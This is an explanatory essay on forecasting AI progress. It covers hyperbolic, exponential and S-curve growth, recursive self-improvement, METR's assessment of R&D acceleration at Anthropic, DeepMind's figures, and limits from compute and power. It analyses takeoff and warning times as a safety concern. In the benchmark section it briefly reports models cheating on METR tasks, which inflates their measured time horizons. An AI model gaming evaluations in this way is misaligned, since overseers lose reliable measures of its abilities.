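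OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, so the claim makes sense only for selected tasks or with human help. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the threshold for that is no easier to place on a chart.

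Suppose we want to know when AI will be able to complete a month of work with 80% reliability. If its horizon starts at the benchmark level of roughly nine hours that Naam's comparison implies and doubles every 3.6 months, AI gets there in early 2028. If the horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles at the same rate, the date is in the second half of 2029. If it starts at 16 minutes but doubles only every 19 months, the date is 2041.

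## Growth that speeds up its own growth

Every wait calculated so far depends on a doubling time that stays the same. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest formula for it is

y = C ÷ (t* − t)

where y is the level on date t, C is a constant, and t* is the date on which the formula reaches infinity. The level doubles whenever half of the remaining time has gone by. With ten years left, the next doubling takes five years, the one after that two and a half, and the third fifteen months. Infinitely many doublings fit into the ten years.

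A quantity that follows a hyperbola grows at a yearly rate of 1 ÷ (t* − t), where t* is the date at which the curve goes to infinity. That rate is 2% with 50 years left and 10% with ten years left. The quantity is also proportional to 1 ÷ (t* − t), so its percentage growth rate doubles each time it doubles.

Anyone who mistakes this for exponential growth will expect the quantity to reach every threshold later than it does. For example, a quantity that grows this way, starting at 1 and reaching infinity in year 100, passes 64 in year 98. The table shows when a forecaster would expect it to reach 64 if, at each date, they measured the current growth rate correctly and assumed it would last.

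| Year of forecast | Level | Current growth rate | Forecast date for reaching 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | year 416 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | year 223 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | year 144 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | year 113 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% | year 102 |

The forecaster moves the date earlier at every revision, but even the last forecast is too late. Fitting an exponential to the whole record works even less well. A curve through the levels in years 0 and 50 doubles every 50 years, so it reaches 64 in year 300. Hyperbolic growth would therefore make forecast dates keep moving earlier, as several AI forecasters' dates did in November 2026. The same would happen if the doubling time were constant and forecasters had initially overestimated it.

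### Friday 13 November 2026

The opposite mistake is to fit a hyperbola to growth that is about to slow down. The best-known example is the forecast of world population in *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Fruit flies in a milk bottle breed more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for food. *Doomsday* proposed that people might do the reverse. People can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive and would grow faster.

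Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve in which the growth rate rises with the number of people. The result was

N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7%, over a period that includes the fall of Rome and the Industrial Revolution.

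The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 was a Friday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke. The paper includes other jokes, such as the prediction that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". They would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also offers a weak defense of its forecast, which is that it extends the data by only 4 percent, adding 69 years to nearly two thousand. The extension is enormous when measured in doublings. By the paper's own formula, population had doubled nearly five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it had to double infinitely often in the remaining 69 years.

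The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

How long the formula worked depends on which figures one compares. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) has it on track through 1973. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total did. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while under the formula it should have passed 2% in 1977 and kept rising. The total stayed ahead for longer because population had grown faster than the formula predicted during the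 1960s, and that lead took until the 1990s to disappear. For about fifteen years after the formula's central assumption had failed, somebody who checked only the number of people would have thought the forecast was doing well.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the assumption as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. Population growth slowed in the 1960s and broke the loop. Technology kept improving and the food supply kept growing, but richer, better-educated parents with access to contraception had fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that population would stop growing if the average family had just over two children, and thought it would be extraordinarily hard to set up a control mechanism to achieve this. The world average is now a little over two, and birth rates fell in most countries without such a mechanism.

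### World output and the year 2047

In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a more careful version of the same idea to estimates of world economic output going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, and random shocks push output above or below its path. He estimated B at about a half, which means an economy has to become four times as large before it grows twice as fast. Von Foerster's value was about 1.

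The shocks set hyperbolic growth back more than they would exponential growth, because an economy left smaller by a bad century also grows more slowly while it catches up. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. Output cannot be infinite, and Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, which could mean collapse as well as explosion.

How firmly to hold the 2047 can be checked by hand. Ignoring the shocks, a hyperbola with power B that is now growing at a rate g reaches infinity after

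time left = 1 ÷ (B × g)

For the date to be 2047, 27 years after 2020, output in 2020 would have needed to be growing at about 7% a year. In the years before the pandemic it grew at about 3%, which would put the date in the late 2080s. The 2047 date therefore depends on the economy returning to a curve it had fallen well below. Projecting from the current growth rate instead of the long history makes the date about forty years later.

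### When AI research would speed itself up

Alexander suggests that AI could restart the feedback loop that stopped in the 1960s. In rich countries, more wealth no longer led to more people, but a company can use its money to buy computer chips and run AI researchers on them.

Suppose AI does all the research at such a company and the number of chips is fixed. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work the company gets from each chip. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. But improvements usually get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more research than the last.

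If doubling the total research ever done exactly doubles efficiency, each new doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. The company has twice as many AI researchers by then, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Growth accelerates only if doubling the total research more than doubles efficiency. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

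Call the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research r. Each efficiency doubling then takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took:

q = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a time d and q is below 1, the total time for an endless series of doublings is

d + dq + dq² + … = d ÷ (1 − q)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Efficiency doublings per doubling of research (r) | q | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
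|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.1 | 64 months | never ends |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | never ends |
| 1.08 | 0.95 | 32 months | 80 months |
| 1.18 | 0.9 | 26 months | 40 months |
| 1.47 | 0.8 | 18 months | 20 months |

Raising r from 1.08 to 1.18 halves the time to infinity, from 80 months to 40. Nobody has measured r nearly that precisely, so a date for infinity calculated this way means very little. The same change in r shifts the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, by only six months. A forecast of when growth will reach a finite threshold is therefore much more reliable. Such thresholds are also what matter in practice, including for how much warning people would get once takeoff had begun.

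No real company would reach the last column, because training a model takes time, however clever the researchers are. If no doubling can take less than a month, then with q at 0.9 the acceleration ends after about 14 doublings, or two and a half years. Growth is then exponential, at one doubling a month. Efficiency would already have risen about 16,000-fold, so this limit prevents infinite growth but not the growth most people would worry about. And r may fall as the easier ideas run out. If it drops below 1, an acceleration that has already started will fade.

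Limited computing power matters sooner, because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to have them. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts,

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes AI labour, and R&D compute is the computing power used to run experiments. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46. If experiments kept needing the same amount of compute, r would then have to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1 for growth to accelerate. More efficient software reduces the compute that many experiments need, so the true threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8.

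All of this assumes that AI can take over the research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research is unusually well suited to automation because so much of it can be scored. For example, a model's error at predicting text it has not seen directly measures progress in the first stage of training. Patel was responding to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot game. Patel's reply is strongest for that first stage, where a good measure has existed for years. It is weaker for qualities such as judgment, which METR's staff found lacking when they asked AI to design new evaluations.

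By the autumn of 2026 the loop was only partly closed. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under supervision, in 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude did at least large parts of the work in more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. As long as people still do part of the research, doubling the efficiency of AI less than doubles the research input.

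### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time jobs, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

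METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which AI progress had looked close to a straight line. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgment was that the pace had about doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

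The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that an earlier company document, published with the model Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models also matter because they don't fit a pattern that the public models alone could support, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace.

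The result also depends on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of handling the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's early scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of the index's tests.

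Staff surveys gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. In Greenblatt's model, making labour 12 times as productive without adding chips would make progress almost four times as fast, which is well above METR's interval. Progress 1.9 times as fast would require labour to be only 3.2 times as productive.

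The amount of code Anthropic's staff produce suggests something in between. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

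Outsiders have to trust METR about the evidence for its conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reasonable defence that explaining the speed-up was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

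There are some reasons for that trust. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also publicly criticized Anthropic, its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration then under way.

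Even taken at face value, a doubling of pace is not hyperbolic growth, which would need the rate to keep rising as the models improve. METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. A company that gives all its researchers a useful tool could double its speed once and then continue steadily at the new speed. METR saw some signs that parts of the growth had sped up further, and it found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them had changed several times as more data came in.

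### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and stressed how uncertain this was. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was more confident that Anthropic had not started increasing its training compute any faster than before, so faster compute growth cannot explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli points out that this leaves out the chips used for experiments. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they have several times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them computing power to match. If labour and R&D compute have both grown by the same factor, the exponents in Greenblatt's model imply that labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect and compute for 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration then falls from 80% to 44%.

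The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, without figures for what the company did. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments cannot also train the next model or serve customers. If Anthropic therefore moved only a few of them to experiments, AI deserves more of the credit.

One could also object that AI caused the extra spending, since there would have been little point in buying more experiments for researchers who had no time to run them. That seems fair as an explanation of the past year, but it matters less for forecasting, because an acceleration that needs more chips at every step can go only as fast as the company can get them. The 44% figure suggests that the loop depends on continued spending, rather than mostly running by itself as the 80% figure suggests.

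### Google DeepMind's smaller number

A month before METR's report, Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human's corrections. Developers handed 11.9% of changes over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

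DeepMind tracks its Gemini models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month until 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 after that, but the difference was not statistically significant. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more investment and computing power, much as Tadepalli does for part of Anthropic's gain.

However, a rate of 0.118 is 1.3 times 0.091, and 1.3 is the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic. About half a year of data is too little to tell a 30% speed-up from chance, so DeepMind's result is compatible with either no acceleration or a modest one. It is evidence against a doubling at DeepMind by that date. The two companies may differ, since Anthropic's researchers may use AI more heavily or in more important parts of their work.

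Google's executives have been much more enthusiastic than its index results would suggest. In the week of the October report, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed its faster pace of development to advances in AI improving AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Something may have changed in those six weeks, but he gave no measurement to compare with the earlier one.

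Even the smaller speed-up would bring dates forward if it lasted. Progress that would have taken four years at the old pace would take 37 months at 1.3 times that pace and 25 months at 1.9 times. Speeding up further would take better algorithms, more chips or both, and chips are already expensive. Mint puts 2026 spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, on AI infrastructure and other initiatives at about $205 billion. Even Alphabet could not keep doubling that amount every few months.

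## Growth that levels off

Nothing can keep doubling forever. Growth that starts out exponential and then flattens traces an S-curve. The standard example is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − y ÷ K)

Here y is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Solving for the level on date t gives

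y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the midpoint, the date when y reaches half of K. The midpoint is also the inflection point. Until then the quantity gains more each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains less.

At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% below r. A doubling time that would be four months without a ceiling is now four months and a day. The next table shows an exponential and two logistic curves that start at 1 with almost the same growth rate.

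| Initial doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 4,503 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 8,676 |

After five doubling times, the two logistic curves are less than 3% apart, though one ceiling is ten times the other. An observer would need measurements accurate to a percent or two to tell them apart, whereas METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13.

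Each doubling of the ceiling delays the midpoint by one doubling time. A forecaster who knows only that the ceiling is between a hundred and a million times the present level can therefore only place the midpoint within a range of about 13 doubling times, and early data will not narrow that range much.

### A late date or no date

A ceiling matters much less for the date of a threshold, provided that it is well above the threshold. For a quantity that starts far below both, the ceiling adds this much to the wait:

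extra wait = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − threshold ÷ ceiling))

| Ceiling | Extra doubling times | Extra wait if the doubling time is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 0.15 | about two weeks |
| 2 times the threshold | 1 | 3.6 months |
| 1.1 times the threshold | 3.5 | 12 months |
| 1.01 times the threshold | 6.7 | 2 years |
| At or below the threshold | | never reached |

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. If AI's horizon levels off at 4,000 hours, AI gets there less than four months late, and if it levels off at 1,900, AI never gets there. Only a narrow band of ceilings produces a delay of several years. So a forecaster who believes in an S-curve but doesn't know the ceiling should mostly divide their probability between "roughly on schedule" and "never", instead of moving the whole forecast back a few years. (Real growth can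 slow down without following a logistic curve, and then long delays are more likely.)

### Spain in March 2020

Epidemics are the textbook case of an S-curve, and during the first wave of COVID-19 many people wanted to know when the curve would bend. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested whether this could be predicted and concluded that it could not.

Their model sorts the population into people who are susceptible, confined at home, infected, and recovered or dead. Susceptible people enter confinement at one rate, and some leave it at another rate because they have essential jobs or break the rules. If confinement is strict enough, the epidemic peaks. Otherwise, cases keep growing, though more slowly, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

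Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's official daily figures up to 29 March, two and a half weeks after schools closed. They used a Bayesian method, which gives the range of parameter values compatible with the data instead of a single best curve. The model matched the past well, but the epidemic peaked under the measures then in force in only 26% of the compatible futures. The 95% range ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially.

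The paper's central estimates show why. Each day, about 6.2% of susceptible people entered confinement and 0.7% of confined people left it. The doubling time of infections then lengthens from 1.7 days to about 31 days, which looks like a dramatic flattening, but infections never peak. With everything else the same, they would peak 54 days after confinement began if 0.1% left each day, after 87 days if 0.3% left, and never if 0.4% left. In March 2020, nobody could have measured the rate at which people left confinement to a tenth of a percentage point.

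Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues used their own model, with values that gave no peak, to generate a complete, error-free set of figures, then fitted the model to the growing part. The possible futures still varied widely, and 3% included a peak.

Infections in Spain peaked around 18 April. The 26% could still have been right, because the forecast assumed unchanged measures, and on 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The end of the epidemic was also hard to date. Three weeks after the peak, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

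Castro and colleagues also warn against fitting a plain logistic curve to an epidemic. A logistic curve can only slow down by approaching a ceiling, so fitting it to slowing growth will produce a ceiling even if the epidemic has none.

### The dispute over METR's curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

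A quantity at its inflection point can double only once more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), a revision of METR's original paper, puts the horizon of o3, one of the best models that spring, at around 110 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. The fitted curve therefore levels off at roughly four hours.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, so the newest models almost entirely determine the fit. By that measure, their S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But METR did not fit its exponential to minimise that error, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues concede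 that the comparison is not rigorous.

METR calls the logistic a poor fit because growth in the time horizon shows no sign of slowing. That is slightly too strong, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential. METR's better objection is that when only the early part of the curve is available, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

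Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model with two S-curves. One is for the base model, which learns from large amounts of text, and the other is for reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that companies began to train into models in 2024. The two multiply:

time horizon ∝ base × (1 + c × reasoning)

where c sets how much reasoning contributes. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection on 21 November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

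The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) replied on 23 February, calling the paper an amusing case of "exponential blindness". OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models on the day the paper appeared, which the reply described as "effectively debunking the paper in real time".

METR's estimates took two weeks longer, but they do count heavily against a four-hour ceiling.

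| Model | When METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The paper did not include the Claude Opus 4.5 estimate, which was seven weeks old when the paper came out. But any one of the early figures could be a fluke, and METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to about three hours. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview removes these doubts because it is so much higher. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives its confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, so even the low end is about twice the fitted ceiling.

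The two-curve model fit the data for longer because it allowed for fast growth until the summer. After the reasoning curve's inflection, though, it allowed the horizon to roughly double at most. METR's long-run trend would have put the horizon at about nine hours in July, which implies a ceiling below 20 hours. By November, METR's estimate was about a work week. That also counts against the two-curve model, but the miss is smaller and the measurements are weaker, since METR had to estimate how long the longest tasks would take people.

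METR's older tests could hardly have settled whether growth was levelling off, because only five of their 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Once a model solves every task, a test can't measure further progress, so the model appears to have stopped improving. Cheating is an even bigger problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June 2026 was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

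Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95%. This is a fair warning about reliability, but it does not justify a forecast that was about the 50% horizon.

Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The later conference version, *Position*, still claims that the data do not support exponential growth, but that claim has held up less well than the paper's new call for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. Their opponents haven't shown that the exponential will continue, either. Each new model above the curve rules out that curve's ceiling and every lower one, but a ceiling ten times higher would have produced nearly the same measurements.

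### One S-curve after another

A long exponential can consist of many S-curves. Suppose engineers introduce a new technology every two years, and each one raises performance eightfold before it stops improving. Performance then doubles every eight months on average, as long as new technologies keep arriving. If the next one takes three years instead of two, the average doubling time over that interval rises to a year, and during the delay the curve looks the same as if growth had ended permanently.

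This works because the gains multiply. If they added, each technology would have to contribute eight times as much as the one before to keep the same pace.

Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for a fixed set of technologies that all start improving at the same rate and level off one by one. At first they all contribute to growth. The growth rate drops each time one levels off, and growth stops when the last one does. So on their account, exponential growth can continue after any single technology levels off, but only with new breakthroughs.

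Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four such generations, from propellers to several kinds of jet. It stopped rising in 1976, at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, because nobody wanted to pay for a faster aircraft that could take off by itself. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, had flown twice as fast in 1967.

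AI may have moved on to a new curve around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It attributed both the speedup and the expected slowdown to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A company that uses 1% of its computing budget for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches half, the amount can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

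This is a better forecast than one made by fitting a curve to the horizons alone, because it is based on a cause and can be checked. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR's latest doubling time still implied tenfold growth a year. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to the tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. If he is right, improvement in these tools was a third growth curve, which was already rising while people argued about the second.

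### What could slow AI down

Growth in computing power has already slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Yet time horizons grew faster over the same period, so a slowdown in one input need not slow the result. Better algorithms probably made up much of the difference. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders thought.

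Electricity sets a limit that is easier to calculate. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. If the largest site's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, the site would need about 92,000 megawatts after five years, roughly a fifth of average US electricity use. Chips will become more efficient, so reaching that level would take longer, but growth at that pace could not continue for decades.

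Money runs out at a similar point. In the quarter Nvidia reported in November 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Five more years of doubling would bring it to almost $15 trillion a year, nearly half the size of the present US economy. Some spending will have to slow much sooner. According to OpenAI, the median researcher there used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for another year, the figure would reach about $785,000 a day.

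Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The more the acceleration depends on such inputs, the more directly these limits apply to AI's abilities.

Data is the hardest input to estimate. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Meanwhile, companies turned to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable answers more than it needs text, so the shortage shifts from text to those tasks. Newsroom America explains that the method is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

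None of these limits looks close enough to prevent the transition by itself. Nvidia's revenue would take five years to approach half the US economy, and in that time a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would double almost 17 times. But investors could lose patience long before then.

People could also slow AI on purpose, as Spain slowed its epidemic. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Forecasters can't predict the outcome of this dispute from the trend in past horizons.

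### Clock speeds and solar panels

Processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip takes per second, rose about thirtyfold in the 1990s and reached 1 gigahertz in 2000. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap projected about 29 gigahertz for 2016. Intel hoped its Pentium 4 line would reach 10 gigahertz, but the fastest version ran at 3.8, and in 2004 the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz model. Two decades later, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz.

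Heat stopped clock speeds from rising as they had before. As transistors shrank, engineers had lowered the voltage in proportion, so faster chips did not run much hotter. In the early 2000s they could no longer do this, because too much current leaked through the tiny transistors. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead, and total computing power kept growing. Extending the trend in transistors per chip gave good forecasts, but the roadmap's forecast of clock speed for 2016 was six or seven times too high.

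With solar power, official forecasters made the opposite mistake. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra, described in Astral Codex Ten, compares the International Energy Agency's successive outlooks with what happened. The agency repeatedly projected that annual installations would level off or decline, but they kept rising. The world installed about 17 gigawatts in 2010 and about 600 in 2024, a doubling every 2.7 years. The agency responds that its outlooks are scenarios based on existing policies, many of which were due to expire. That is true, but readers used them as forecasts. Similarly, the UN repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out in countries where they went on falling.

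The extrapolators were right that trends often continue, and the sceptics were right that exponentials always end. The cases differ in whether anybody could name the limit and say how near it was. Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned in 2001 that chips on their current path would within the decade give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. That put the limit only a few doublings away. Solar panels, by contrast, supplied well under 1% of the world's electricity in 2010, and on a logistic curve, growth that far below the ceiling has barely begun to slow. Panels were also getting cheaper as factories made more of them, which kept bringing in new buyers.

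The time horizon isn't much like either case. Nobody has a calculation like Gelsinger's for it, and nobody knows how close it is to its ceiling. A commenter on *All exponentials are eventually s-curves* observes that most predictions of when a curve will bend are far off, and another replies that a model should still include the bend, since it will come.

For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, by which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another t years is

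t ÷ (T + t)

The essay says to count from the last time the trend changed. METR's trend sped up around 2024, which gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. Counting instead from 2019, seven years before the essay, as the start of the current era of AI gives 22%. The rule covers changes in either direction, so part of the 50% is the chance that growth speeds up again.

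## How much warning to expect and how to act on it

Getting the date wrong matters less if people can see a takeoff coming in time to respond. How long they have depends on the doubling time and how far the process has gone when they notice it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would not agree they had noticed anything until it was too late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

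### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10% of the time. When three real participants shared a room, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups.

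Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who also look calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that outsiders have even less chance of seeing such breakthroughs coming, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows. People who say "fifty years" often mean that they don't see how to do it, and they feel that way whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two.

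Yudkowsky also thinks that experts judge the distance by how hard their own work feels. Their tools improve, but they move on to harder problems, so the work never starts to feel easy. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One of the answers was scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. (A model reached about 90% in mid-2019, so that prediction held, but by less than a year.)

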